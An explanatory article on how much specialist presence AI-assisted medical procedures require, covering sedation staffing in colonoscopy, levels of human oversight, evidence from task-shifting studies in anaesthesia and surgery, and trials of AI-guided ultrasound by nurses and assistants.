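# How much human expertise AI-assisted medical procedures need, and how a society can decide

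## What jobs does a medical procedure involve, and where can a human stand when AI does some of them?

An AI-assisted medical procedure is an examination or treatment in which software does part of the work a trained person would otherwise do. The software may show a nurse where to place an ultrasound probe, adjust the flow of a drug, or read the resulting scan. To decide how much human expertise must remain, hospitals and regulators usually ask whether the procedure still needs a specialist (a doctor or equivalent with full postgraduate training in the field) or whether a technician can manage alone. A technician is a health worker trained for specific tasks rather than the whole specialty; nurses, radiographers and medical assistants often work in that role. The question is hard to answer for a procedure as a whole because a procedure consists of several jobs, and a specialist may matter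 a great deal for one and hardly at all for another.

### A colonoscopy, job by job

In a colonoscopy, a doctor, usually a gastroenterologist, passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, looks for cancers and polyps (growths that can turn into cancers), and removes polyps along the way. Most American patients are sedated first, and who else is in the room depends largely on the type of sedation.

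*Minimum staffing requirements for the performance of GI endoscopy* (2010), a guideline from the American Society for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, describes the team for each kind of sedation. Under moderate sedation, the doctor assesses the patient and plans the sedation beforehand. A registered nurse gives the drugs under the doctor's supervision and monitors the patient's vital signs and comfort. Once the patient is stable, the nurse may also help with small tasks that can be interrupted at once, such as taking a biopsy. For a difficult polyp, a second assistant, who need not be licensed, joins so that the nurse can keep monitoring the patient. Assistants press on the abdomen, work the forceps and snares, and sometimes hold the camera still while the doctor does something delicate. If a nurse gives propofol, a fast-acting drug, for deep sedation, that nurse should only give the drug and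 monitor the patient. If an anaesthetist or nurse anaesthetist takes over the sedation, one technical assistant is enough, and the guideline does not require another nurse.

The nurses' society does ask for one. Agrawal and Jain (2018), in *Staffing at Ambulatory Endoscopy Centers in the United States*, note that neither society cites any data for its position. They surveyed 172 outpatient units in Texas, and 65 replied. Of the 63 that used an anaesthesia specialist for at least some cases, 37 had no registered nurse in the room for those cases. Of the 26 that did, 18 gave regulation as a reason and only 4 gave patient safety. The survey does not settle the disagreement, because it did not measure safety under either arrangement and Jain is also the first-named author of the ASGE guideline. ASGE conceded in 2010 that objective evidence linking staffing to patient outcomes was lacking, and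 still says in its updated guidance that direct evidence is limited. The human team that AI might change therefore rests mostly on expert opinion and local habit, and has not been shown to be the best arrangement.

Seven jobs turn up in this room, and in some form in any procedure.

| Job | In a colonoscopy under sedation | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the patient | Deciding that this person needs the examination and can safely have sedation | Referring doctor, then endoscopist |
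| Planning | Picking the drug and the depth of sedation; arranging extra help for a difficult polyp | Endoscopist or anaesthetist |
| Carrying out the manual steps | Steering the camera, removing polyps, injecting the sedative | Endoscopist, nurse, assistant |
| Monitoring | Watching consciousness, breathing, oxygen and blood pressure | Nurse or anaesthesia provider |
| Interpreting | Recognising a polyp on the screen; later, examining the tissue under a microscope | Endoscopist, then pathologist |
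| Rescuing | Opening a blocked airway; stopping a bleed | Whoever present has the training |
| Answering for the result | Explaining the outcome, and bearing responsibility for a missed cancer or an injury | Endoscopist and the unit |

Monitoring a patient and rescuing one are different jobs, as sedation shows. According to *Unscheduled Procedural Sedation* (2026), a policy statement from the American College of Emergency Physicians, all sedatives and commonly used opioids except ketamine can produce any depth of sedation, from slight drowsiness to general anaesthesia, depending on the dose and the patient's response. A team aiming for moderate sedation will therefore sometimes sedate a patient more deeply than it intended. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2004), in a statement on propofol last amended in 2019, adds that the drug has no antidote and that whoever gives it should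 be able to rescue a patient who slips, even briefly, into general anaesthesia. Rescue here means managing the airway and giving advanced life support until the patient returns to the intended depth. A person or device that monitors the patient can detect falling oxygen levels without being able to manage the airway or provide life support.

In a wider sense, rescue means recognising and treating any complication before it causes lasting harm. An endoscopist can often stop a bleeding polyp stump through the endoscope, but a hole in the bowel wall may need a surgeon, who has to be called in. Even without AI, the team in the room cannot treat every emergency.

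Who can monitor a sedated patient depends partly on who has attention to spare. The American Society of Anesthesiologists notes that a doctor who directs moderate sedation while performing a procedure may have divided attention, and for propofol it wants the person monitoring to do nothing else. The rules for moderate sedation are looser. A review of guidelines, *Sedation practices for routine gastrointestinal endoscopy*, found several American societies agreeing that one nurse can both monitor and do brief tasks. A Canadian nurses' society wanted two health professionals present but did not say who they should be. Of the 17 documents that dealt with monitoring staff, only three gave the level of evidence or the strength of the recommendation.

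### Three things AI can do

AI can guide the operator, the person who handles the device and the patient. For example, ultrasound software can show a nurse who has never trained in ultrasound which way to tilt or slide the probe until the heart comes into view.

It can also act by itself, as when a machine changes the dose of a sedative in response to the patient's breathing with nobody touching the pump. (Sedasys, a propofol machine built for colonoscopy, worked roughly like this.)

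AI can also interpret results. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses software that analyses bone marrow smears, a demanding job for which expert pathologists are scarce. In colonoscopy, software can mark suspected polyps on the live video.

An AI system should be called autonomous if its output or action takes effect without a human checking that case first, even if the system does nothing physical. Scan-reading software that sends a "normal" result straight to the patient is therefore autonomous, but it would not be if a radiologist had to sign each report first.

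Each of the three AI roles reduces the human work in particular jobs. Guidance helps with the manual steps, interpretation helps with reading the image, and a self-adjusting pump takes over the dosing and some of the monitoring. None of the example systems opens an airway or can be held accountable to a patient for what went wrong.

### Where the specialist can be

The specialist's place relative to the procedure is the level of presence. Six levels cover the practical possibilities:

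1. The specialist does the work.
2. The specialist is in the room while someone else operates, and can take over within seconds.
3. The specialist is on site and immediately available, but may be busy with something that can wait.
4. The specialist is reachable remotely, by telephone or video, and can advise but cannot touch the patient.
5. The specialist reviews the images, the record or the result afterwards.
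6. The specialist is absent, and plays no part in the case.

One case can use more than one level. In its propofol statement, the American Society of Anesthesiologists says the responsible physician should be physically present throughout sedation and then immediately available until the patient is discharged from recovery. Different jobs in the same case can also have different levels. For example, the endoscopist removes a polyp, and a pathologist reviews the tissue days later.

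When a doctor reviews an AI's work afterwards, it matters whether the review comes before or after the result takes effect. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), an AI system takes the patient's history but must not offer a diagnosis or a treatment plan. The patient gets advice only after a primary care doctor has reviewed the system's findings, so the doctor controls what comes of the conversation without having taken part in it. A doctor who samples last month's cases has no control over those cases, though the sample may help improve the service.

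### Which human, in which loop?

Policy documents often ask for a "human in the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), drawing on European Union guidance, distinguishes three roles. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's decisions and corrects its outputs in real time. A human on the loop supervises a low-risk system and can step in for critical decisions. A human in command has ultimate authority over the system, even if it is autonomous. These definitions differ in how active the human is, but they do not specify what the human must know how to do.

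If a hospital's policy requires a human in the loop for an automatic sedation pump, an unlicensed assistant with a finger on the pause button would meet the requirement. An anaesthetist standing at the patient's head would also meet it, as would, on a generous reading, a gastroenterologist who reviews the week's records on Friday. If the patient stopped breathing, their chances would be quite different in the three cases. The policy therefore has to specify who the human is, what training they have, when they are involved, and what power they have to stop or correct the pump.

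One person may hold several roles in a procedure, which makes it harder to specify the human's role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) models oversight as a control loop in which an overseer monitors the work, assesses the risk, and decides whether to intervene. Its example is a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system, overrides it when it is wrong, and reports the pattern of errors to others. This arrangement is efficient, but when the radiologist is away, the system has neither a user nor an overseer.

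Training is a problem for the bone marrow software because only expert pathologists can check it, and its developers are building it mainly because those experts are scarce. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* warns that the person "nominally in the loop" may become less able to catch errors as the software does more of the reading.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), on autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, proposes a test of human power over such systems for anyone buying one. A deployment fails the test, however accurate the system is, unless a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking clinical effect until a human has reviewed it. This works well for a diagnosis, which can usually wait an hour. It works badly for a pump that changes a dose every few seconds, because nobody can review each change in advance. A stop button isn't enough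 for the pump either, because someone must also be able to rescue the patient once the machine has stopped.

Constant expert review raises cost and mental workload, and reviewers apply different standards, according to *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems in general, not in medicine. The paper favours selective oversight, but that leaves open when to call a human, which human to call, and how to settle a disagreement. In a medical procedure, someone has to answer those questions before the patient arrives.

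### Operator skill and specialist distance

Much of the argument over staffing merges two questions. How much skill does the operator need? And how near must a specialist be?

How skilled the operator must be and how close the specialist must be can vary independently. Agrawal and Jain report that in Texas a surgical technician may inject saline or dye beneath the bowel lining if the technician is competent to do it and a physician supervises directly and continuously. The technician needs only a narrow skill but works beside a specialist. By contrast, a highly skilled sonographer in a rural clinic may send images to a radiologist a hundred miles away, who reads them the next day. The anaesthesiologists' propofol statement sets the two requirements separately, with one passage on what the person giving the drug must be able to do and another on where the responsible physician must be.

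AI that guides an operator's hands mainly affects how much skill the operator needs. It may let a less skilled operator get a usable picture, but it doesn't slow down a complication. How far away a specialist can safely be depends on how fast things can go wrong and on who is already there to put them right. A blurred ultrasound image usually means the patient needs a repeat scan, whereas a blocked airway must be cleared within a few minutes. So a scan may need little skill from its operator and no specialist on site, while sedation may still need someone in the room who can take over the patient's breathing, even if a machine has made it almost effortless to deliver.

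The person who rescues the patient when something goes wrong need not be an anaesthetist. If the operator is trained to do it, the specialist can be further away, so the question of who operates the device affects the question of how near a specialist must be. Nurses who give sedation are a partial example. *Nurse-Administered Sedation in Digestive Endoscopy* reports that as demand for endoscopy grew, nurses took on sedation that only anaesthetists had once given, and that this created a need for specific training and certification. People who treat the two questions as one tend to make one of two mistakes. Some conclude that no specialist need be near because the device is easy to use. Others conclude that a specialist must do everything because the complications are dangerous, when a specialist down the corridor might have been enough.

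### Too little expertise, and too much

Both mistakes hurt patients. The American Society of Anesthesiologists worries that people from outside anaesthesia may not recognise that sedation and general anaesthesia are a continuum, and may accidentally give general anaesthesia without the training to respond. Anaesthetists have an interest in saying so, but emergency physicians, who give sedation themselves and have the opposite interest, describe the same continuum in their policy, so the danger is not just something anaesthetists claim to protect their own work.

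Requiring too much human expertise harms people who are still waiting for a procedure, where the harm is hard to see. NHS England's *NHS Diagnostic Waiting Times and Activity Data* (2026) reports that 79,140 people in England were waiting for a colonoscopy at the end of June 2026. Of these, 32.0% had waited six weeks or more, against a standard of less than 1%. A year earlier, 66,939 people were waiting, and between the two dates the number of colonoscopies done per month fell from 57,725 to 56,242. These figures do not show that staffing rules caused the queue. Hospitals have told NHS England of problems ranging from broken machines to staff shortages, and a lighter staffing rule would help only with the shortages.

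In radiology the link to staffing is more direct. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* estimates that the United Kingdom has 2,313 fewer full-time consultants than it needs, a shortfall of 32%. The college campaigns for more radiologists and sets its own measure of need, so its percentage deserves some caution, but every department replied. About four in five of the doctors who run radiology departments knew of patients whose condition had worsened because of delays caused by the shortage. The census also found that 75% of departments used AI. Among those using it to help interpret images, nearly three quarters reported no effect on workload, so buying the software does not by itself free specialists' time.

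The United States had 48,532 active anaesthesiologists (the American term for anaesthetists) in 2023, of whom 43,755 cared for patients, according to *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), from the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) projected that supply would meet 86% of demand in 2037. Its newer projection is 83% for 2038, as reported in Becker's *The physician shortage by specialty in 2038*.

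Such percentages depend partly on who else is allowed to do the work. The United States also had 50,350 nurse anaesthetists in 2024, not counting the self-employed, and HRSA notes that nurse practitioners and physician assistants may ease the shortage in some specialties. Shortages also vary by location. Using HRSA's projections, Advisory Board (2026) reports that in 2038 physician supply across all specialties will meet 95% of demand in metropolitan areas and 42% outside them. A rule that a specialist must be in the room may cause a city hospital some expense and rescheduling, but it may mean that the procedure isn't available in a small town.

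## How well do non-specialists do specialists' procedures without AI?

Health services were giving specialists' work to other people long before AI could help. Moving defined tasks from more highly trained to less highly trained health workers is usually called task shifting, and its results without AI are the baseline for any claim about AI. If nurses with guidance software match doctors in a trial, the software helped only if the same nurses would have done worse without it.

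The quality of the evidence varies by procedure. Randomised trials cover planned hernia repair and diagnostic endoscopy, in which sudden harm to patients is rare. Patients can come to sudden harm under anaesthesia, but researchers studying it have mostly had to use billing records.

### Anaesthesia: millions of patients and no clear answer

In the United States, an anaesthesiologist or a nurse anaesthetist may give an anaesthetic alone, or the two may work as a team. *Anesthesiologist direction and patient outcomes* (Silber, Kennedy and colleagues, 2000) used claims to Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to study elderly patients who had general or orthopaedic surgery in Pennsylvania between 1991 and 1994. It counted a case as "directed" if an anaesthesiologist billed for giving the anaesthetic or for medically directing whoever gave it. Medical direction required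 the anaesthesiologist to examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the plan, be present in the operating suite, provide care afterwards, and direct no more than four cases at once.

The directed group had 194,430 patients and the undirected group had 23,010. After adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals, the odds of dying within 30 days were 8% higher in the undirected group, or about 2.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Complications were equally common in both groups, but among patients who had one, 6.9 more per 1,000 died when care was undirected. Researchers call a death after a complication a "failure to rescue".

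One would expect this pattern if anaesthesiologists mattered more for rescuing patients than for preventing complications, but the data are too weak to establish that. In a brief on the study, Silber (2000) notes that Medicare claims record complications poorly. For 61% of the undirected cases there was no separate bill for anaesthesia, so a hospital-employed doctor, a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee might have given the anaesthetic. Medicare also required a physician to supervise every case, though not necessarily an anaesthesiologist. The study therefore compared direction by an anaesthesiologist with a mixture of other arrangements. It did not test nurses working without any doctor.

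Undirected cases were also more common in smaller hospitals with less technology. The result held when the researchers adjusted for each hospital, which is reassuring, but hospitals differ so much that even a small error in adjustment could matter. *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery* (Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek, 2026) studied 41,506 Swiss patients and found that the odds of death differed by a factor of 3.1 between the best and worst hospitals. The difference between directed and undirected cases in Pennsylvania was 10%.

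A 2001 change in Medicare's rules created something closer to an experiment by letting state governors opt out of the requirement that a surgeon or anaesthesiologist supervise nurse anaesthetists. Fourteen had opted out by 2005. In *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision By Physicians*, Dulisse and Cromwell (2010) analysed 481,440 hospital stays from 1999 to 2005 and found that deaths and complications did not rise in the states that opted out. The two economists recommended dropping the requirement everywhere.

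However, opting out seems to have changed very little about who gave the anaesthetics. The share of operations with a nurse anaesthetist working alone rose by about five percentage points in both groups of states, from 17.6% to 22.5% in those that opted out and from 7.0% to 12.0% in the others. The study is therefore decent evidence that the rule change did no harm, but weak evidence about the effects of actually removing supervision.

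Dulisse and Cromwell also found that, in states that kept the rule, patients of nurse anaesthetists working alone had 10% lower odds of death than patients of anaesthesiologists working alone. But the anaesthesiologists' cases were more complex. They scored about one point higher on a billing scale, and each point was associated with 7% higher mortality. The economists adjusted for this, but their records contained no rating of how ill each patient was before surgery. The yearly figures are also noisy. Among anaesthesiologists working alone in opt-out states, the adjusted death rate fell from 3.82% in 2004 to 1.32% in 2005, and their skill can hardly have changed that much in a year. The American Association of Nurse Anesthetists paid for the study.

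Cochrane's *Physician anaesthetists versus nurse anaesthetists for surgical patients* (2014), a review by Lewis and colleagues, included six studies, among them both of these. The six covered more than 1.5 million patients. Five were from the United States and one was from Haiti, and none was randomised. The studies differed too much to combine, and their results conflicted. Four had funding that could have influenced the reporting of their results. Lewis and colleagues concluded that nobody could say definitively whether one type of anaesthesia care was better.

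The American Society of Anesthesiologists took this as support, announcing in *Nurse anesthetist care not equal to physician anesthesiologist led care* (2014) that the review had found no scientific evidence that nurse anaesthetists' care was as safe and effective as anaesthesiologists'. That is true, but the review also gave no good evidence that their care was less safe. A later review by CADTH, a Canadian agency that assesses health technologies, again had only non-randomised clinical studies. Meanwhile, 22 American states have opted out, according to *Modelling the economic constraints and consequences of anaesthesia associate expansion*, a British review.

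Even a clear answer would not help much in judging technicians with a few weeks of training, because the dispute is about two groups with long training. By 2010, American nurse anaesthetists needed a degree, at least a year in acute care and then a two- or three-year master's programme.

### Who gets which patient

These studies are hard to interpret mainly because nobody assigns patients to providers at random. Whoever draws up an operating list will usually give a frail, breathless patient to the most experienced person available, so the specialist's patients may die more often however good the specialist is. Researchers can adjust for age, diagnosis and type of operation, but not for something a colleague noticed and never wrote down. The bias can also favour specialists, because a hospital without an anaesthesiologist may lack other things that keep patients alive.

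Research on caesareans in Africa shows how much comparisons can be distorted when one group gets more dangerous cases. In several countries, caesareans are performed by associate clinicians (called clinical officers in some places), who have more clinical training than nurses and less than doctors. Van Duinen and colleagues (2019), in *Caesarean section performed by medical doctors and associate clinicians in Sierra Leone*, followed patients at all nine hospitals in the country where both groups operated. Associate clinicians did 443 operations, after which one woman died. Doctors did 831, after which 15 died. The death rate was eight times as high for the doctors' patients, probably because doctors got the more dangerous cases. One sign of this is that they did a larger share of the operations outside office hours.

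In Malawi the raw difference was in the opposite direction. *Postoperative outcome of caesarean sections and other major emergency obstetric surgery* (Chilopora, Pereira and colleagues, 2007) covers 2,131 operations at 38 district hospitals over three months. Clinical officers did 90% of the simple caesareans. Of the women they operated on, 22 died (1.2%), compared with one (0.4%) of those operated on by doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, and Chilopora and colleagues described the outcomes as almost identical. But with only one death in the doctors' group, the study was too small to distinguish equal safety from a threefold difference in death rates.

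Wilson and colleagues (2011) pooled six non-randomised studies comparing caesareans by clinical officers with those by doctors. The studies took place in Burkina Faso, Malawi, Mozambique, Tanzania and Zaire, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2017), which rates the review as well conducted. Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference in mothers' deaths, but the odds of death with clinical officers could have been anywhere from a fifth lower to nearly three times as high. Wounds reopened more often after clinical officers' operations (odds ratio 1.89), which could reflect technique and is a reason to be careful about claiming that outcomes are the same.

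Selection also affects studies of supervision. *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* covers about 24,000 operations by consultants and by residents, who are doctors still in training. Residents' patients were no more likely to die when the resident was unsupervised (hazard ratio 1.01). But consultants presumably leave a resident alone when they trust the resident and the fracture looks simple, so the result may show only that consultants are good at judging when a resident can operate alone.

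### One specialist, several operating rooms

One specialist commonly covers several rooms at once, an arrangement between having a specialist in each room and having none. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), by Burns and colleagues, examined major operations other than heart surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. The researchers used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to work out how many operations each was covering at once. They then matched patients by their characteristics, operation and hospital, which left 578,815 patients for analysis.

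| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients who died or had a major complication |
|---|---|
| More than one, up to two | 5.06% |
| More than two, up to three | 5.25% |
| More than three, up to four | 5.75% |

About seven more patients per 1,000 had a bad outcome at the heaviest load in the table than at the lightest. If hospitals tend to give an anaesthesiologist extra rooms when the patients are healthy, this difference would understate the harm from heavier loads. But wards may also be stretched on the days when anaesthesiologists are, which could explain some of the difference. In the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload*, the researcher Kheterpal acknowledges that others need to replicate the finding.

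The study has no group without an anaesthesiologist, so it cannot settle the argument about nurses working alone. It does suggest that an "immediately available" anaesthesiologist is less available when covering four rooms at once. The same concern would apply to one specialist backing up several operators who use AI.

Countries differ widely in how many cases one physician may supervise. In the United States, Medicare's definition of medical direction allows a physician to direct four cases at once. Japan's anaesthesia society wants one physician for each nurse and no physician covering several rooms, according to *Anesthesia Assistants (Nurses and Non-nurses) in Japan*. The society sees the nurse as an extra layer of safety, so its arrangement lightens anaesthetists' work without letting them take on more patients.

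### Two randomised trials

Randomisation removes the problem of who gets which patient, and in surgery and endoscopy some researchers have managed it.

*Outcomes After Elective Inguinal Hernia Repair Performed by Associate Clinicians* (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at a rural hospital in Sierra Leone, which has fewer than one surgeon per 100,000 people. The researchers randomly assigned 230 men with a groin hernia to have it repaired by either an associate clinician or a doctor. All the operators already repaired hernias with stitches. For the trial, they learned to reinforce the repair with mesh in a day of theory and one to three days of supervised operating. Senior surgeons had to pass them before they could take part.

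The researchers decided in advance to call the associate clinicians no worse than the doctors if the trial ruled out a recurrence rate more than five percentage points higher. This limit, the largest loss of performance they would accept, is called the non-inferiority margin. After a year, the hernia had come back in 1 of 109 men treated by associate clinicians and 7 of 102 treated by doctors. After five years, the recurrence rates were 1.7% for associate clinicians and 7.0% for doctors, a difference just short of statistical significance (Ashley, Ashley and colleagues, 2025, *Outcomes after elective inguinal hernia repair with mesh performed by associate clinicians*).

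Neither group were specialists. The doctors had finished medical school and an internship but had no formal surgical training, whereas the associate clinicians had three years of it. So the trial shows that surgical training can matter more than a medical degree, but not that a surgeon's full training is unnecessary. The Sierra Leone trial had only five doctors and six associate clinicians, so one or two weak operators could account for much of the difference. Ashley and colleagues cite indirect evidence on how non-specialists compare with surgeons. In a study in Ghana, hernias recurred in 0.9% of patients treated by non-specialist doctors and 2.8% of those treated by surgeons.

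The British trial dealt with a procedure closer to the colonoscopy of the previous section. *Effectiveness of nurse delivered endoscopy* (Williams and Russell, 2009) compared 67 doctors and 30 nurses at 23 hospitals as they examined either the stomach and gullet or the lower part of the large bowel. Williams and Russell found no significant difference in outcome after a day, a month or a year, except that patients were more satisfied with the nurses after one day. The nurses also examined the stomach and gullet more thoroughly.

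The hospitals allocated patients before asking for their consent, to disturb normal practice as little as possible. Of the 4,128 people allocated, 1,888 joined the trial, and those who agreed to see a nurse may have differed from those who agreed to see a doctor. Using nurses did not save money. *Nurse delivered endoscopy*, an editorial on the trial and its companion cost study, concludes that doctors seemed more cost-effective.

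### What the successful cases have in common

Hernia repair and diagnostic endoscopy are narrow tasks that an operator can repeat often enough to become good at them. The systematic review *Assessing the impact of anaesthetic and surgical task-shifting globally* similarly concludes that non-specialists seem able to perform common, simple operations safely, though the hernia trial was its only randomised study. The review included only five studies of anaesthesia, and their results conflicted.

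Both trials also excluded difficult patients. In Sierra Leone, 531 of the 918 people screened for the training course or the trial did not meet the criteria. The researchers accepted only fairly healthy men whose hernia could be pushed back in and had not been repaired before. They excluded women, children and emergency patients, all of whom a district hospital has to treat. In Britain, Williams and Russell left out patients who were likely to need treatment during the endoscopy.

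The training in Sierra Leone was short, but it built on years of related work and ended in a test. Two of the 13 trainees did not reach the standard. Specialists taught the course and a doctor checked every patient before discharge, so the associate clinicians were not working on their own. Help was less certain later. Among the men from the course and the trial whose hernia came back within a year, four needed an emergency reoperation, and a specialist surgeon performed only one of these.

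In *Task Shifting: Global Recommendations and Guidelines* (2008), written mainly for HIV care in countries short of staff, the World Health Organization called for similar safeguards: standardised training, certification of competence, regular supervision and a working referral system. Evidence4Health's *New WHO recommendations* (2012) reports further WHO recommendations for maternal and newborn care.

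No study here removed one of these features to see what would happen, so we don't know whether good results depend on all of them. Emergency caesareans lack at least one, since the operator cannot choose only healthy patients. The results there are less clear, though they may still justify letting non-specialists operate. *Economics of Task‐Shifting in Surgery* found that non-specialists did the larger share of operations in district hospitals in all eight studies that measured output. A somewhat higher risk of a wound reopening may be well worth accepting where the alternative is no operation, but there is less reason to accept it in a city hospital with surgeons on site.

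### Rare complications

The randomised trials are far too small to show whether non-specialists handle rare but serious complications as well as specialists do. No patient in the hernia trial died within 30 days, but each group had only about 115 men. Even if the true risk of death in one group were 1%, there would be a nearly one-in-three chance of seeing no deaths in that group. A complication that affects one endoscopy patient in several thousand would probably not have occurred among the 1,888 people studied.

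Larger databases contain more of these events but bring back the problem of selection. A third approach is to start from the injured patients. *Equivalence between physicians and associate clinicians* (Ngongo, Raassen and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,290 women in Tanzania and Malawi who developed a fistula after a caesarean. A fistula is an abnormal opening, often between the bladder and the vagina, that causes incontinence. Most result from long obstructed labour, but some are surgical accidents. Accidents accounted for 24.6% of the fistulas after associate clinicians' operations and 29.2% after doctors'. The researchers judged the two groups equivalent, allowing a difference of up to 13.5 percentage points.

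That margin is wide. A more serious problem is that the percentages are shares of all fistulas, and nobody knows how many caesareans each group performed. If one group's patients had twice as many fistulas of both kinds per thousand operations, the share due to accidents would be the same, and the study would still find the two groups equivalent.

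## Can nurses and assistants guided by AI take diagnostic ultrasound images?

The hernia and endoscopy trials were too small to show how non-specialists cope with rare disasters. This is much less of a problem for ultrasound, because holding a probe against the skin hardly ever injures anyone. The danger is a misleading image, which may lead a doctor to reassure a patient whose heart is failing. The important questions are therefore whether a nurse or assistant with guidance software can get the right images, and what doctors can safely conclude from them.

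### Why the operator matters so much

An ultrasound operator has to find the picture by hand, while a CT scanner produces its picture largely by itself. The probe shows a thin slice of the body, and bone and air block its sound waves, so for a heart scan (an echocardiogram) the operator must aim between the ribs at a moving organ. A full examination needs several standard slices, called views, each with its own probe position and angle. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography* that the shape of the chest, the position of the heart and the patient's breathing make every examination different.

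*Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance by Huh and Park (2026), describes scanning as a physical skill that takes constant small changes in the probe's position, angle and pressure. It notes that if the operator never finds the right view, no expert or algorithm can recover the missing information afterwards.

In the United States, the person with this skill is usually a sonographer, who trains for at least two years. Sonographers are technicians in the sense used here, though highly skilled ones, and a cardiologist normally interprets their images. They are scarce in many places. Australia has about six per 100,000 people, and fewer than four in some regions, according to *Task-shifting to nonexperts using artificial intelligence-guided point-of-care ultrasound* (Wright, Soh and colleagues, 2026).

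### How the software guides the probe

The most studied program is Caption Guidance, from the company Caption Health (formerly Bay Labs). To build it, 15 sonographers scanned people of different sizes, some with heart disease, while a system recorded how the image changed as the probe moved. This gave more than five million data points. Sonographers and cardiologists added about 500,000 labels, rating images and suggesting how to improve them. The finished software works from the live ultrasound image alone and needs no tracker on the probe. Narang, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of a deep-learning algorithm to guide novices to acquire echocardiograms*, describe what happens for each view:

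1. The screen shows roughly where to put the probe on the chest and what the finished view should look like.
2. As the operator scans, the software estimates how far the probe is from the ideal position and angle. A quality meter on the screen rises as the probe gets closer.
3. When the software recognises the image, it displays one of 81 instructions, such as to rotate the probe slowly anticlockwise. It updates its guidance ten times a second.
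4. If the meter stays above a set threshold for at least two seconds, the software records a clip automatically.
5. If two minutes pass without an automatic recording, the operator can save the best two seconds so far or keep trying.

The developers set a high threshold for automatic recording, so the software seldom records a useless image, though it sometimes misses a usable one. In the trial by Narang and colleagues, experts rated 93.8% of the automatically recorded clips as good enough for diagnosis. But the software automatically recorded only 46.2% of the nurses' clips, so the nurses often had to use the fallback and decide for themselves when to stop trying.

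Caption Health's lung software works a little differently, because a lung examination covers eight zones of the chest and doesn't need precise slices. The software labels landmarks such as the ribs and the diaphragm. It also marks B-lines, bright streaks that can indicate fluid in the lungs. Marking B-lines involves a little interpretation, so software can help someone acquire an image and interpret it at the same time.

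### The hospital trials

Narang and colleagues gave the heart software to eight nurses with no ultrasound experience. Each nurse scanned 30 patients, 240 in all, who were already due to have a heart scan at one of two American hospitals. A sonographer then scanned the same patients on the same type of machine without AI. Five cardiologists judged whether each nurse's scan was good enough to assess the size of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber), how well it pumped, the size of the right ventricle, and whether there was a significant amount of fluid around the heart. The researchers' target was for 80% of the nurses' scans to be good enough for each of these four assessments.

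Trost and colleagues used nearly the same design to test a rival program, HeartFocus, in New York and Bordeaux. Their eight nurses had half a day of training and practised on up to nine patients before scanning 240 others. The table gives the share of examinations that the cardiologists found good enough for each judgement.

| What the cardiologists had to judge | Narang and colleagues: nurses with AI | Trost and colleagues: nurses with AI | Trost and colleagues: experts without AI |
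|---|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle, size and function | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Fluid around the heart | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Right ventricle, size | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Aortic valve | 91.7% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Tricuspid valve | 83.3% | 95.4% | 99.2% |
| Inferior vena cava, size | 57.5% | 78.3% | 98.3% |

The nurses did very well on the broad questions. They did worst on the inferior vena cava, the large vein that returns blood from the lower body. Experts could image this vein in almost all of the same patients in New York and Bordeaux, so the patients' anatomy doesn't explain the nurses' weaker results. DESKi, the company that makes HeartFocus, paid for the study and employed four of its authors. However, *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators* (Shittu and Quaye, 2025) reports that Mor-Avi and colleagues got similar results when they tested a third program with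 nurses and trainee doctors.

For lungs, the main study is *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, by Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025). It covered 176 patients with shortness of breath at four sites. Each patient was scanned once by an AI-guided operator and once by a lung ultrasound expert without AI. Five expert reviewers, who did not know who had performed each scan, judged 98.3% of the AI-guided examinations good enough for diagnosis. The difference from the experts' scans was not statistically significant.

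Nurses did 82 of the 176 scans in this study, and medical assistants, a phlebotomist (who normally takes blood) and a pharmacy technician did 56. Four physicians with lung ultrasound experience did the other 38, according to Baloescu and colleagues' supplement. Including the physicians can't have raised the success rate much, because only three examinations fell short, and even if non-physicians did all three, their success rate would still be about 98%. The non-physicians each had a half-hour presentation and two and a half hours of supervised practice, and then had to complete a full examination on three test subjects.

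### How much of this is the software's doing?

None of these trials had novices scan without AI, so they can't show how much the software helped beyond the short course. Trost and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future trial have the same novices scan with and without AI.

Two small randomised trials, which Shittu and Quaye summarise, compared scanning with and without AI help. In Karni and colleagues' trial of 48 medical students, those with AI feedback obtained a standard view through the tip of the heart in 88% of attempts, against 76% for the others. In Baum and colleagues' trial of 43 trainee doctors, those with an AI-enabled device took a median of 57 seconds to get the same view, against 85 seconds for those with standard training, and were better at recognising a weakly pumping heart (85% against 50%). The software therefore probably helps, but medical students and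 doctors know more anatomy than many assistants, so the benefit to an assistant could be larger or smaller.

Training still seems to matter when operators use AI. Wright and colleagues' review describes a study in a neurological intensive care unit where 42 operators had a ten-minute introduction and did a median of two scans each. Between 28% and 53% of the images were interpretable, depending on the view. Very sick patients are harder to scan, so the short introduction may only partly explain these low rates. *Decentralized community-based hub-intermediary-spoke model for rapid cardiac ultrasound triage* describes a community screening programme in which AI analysed the images. Four novices had four weeks of training and still improved with practice, capturing all three required views within ten minutes in 88.0% of examinations at first and 92.2% after about 400 cases.

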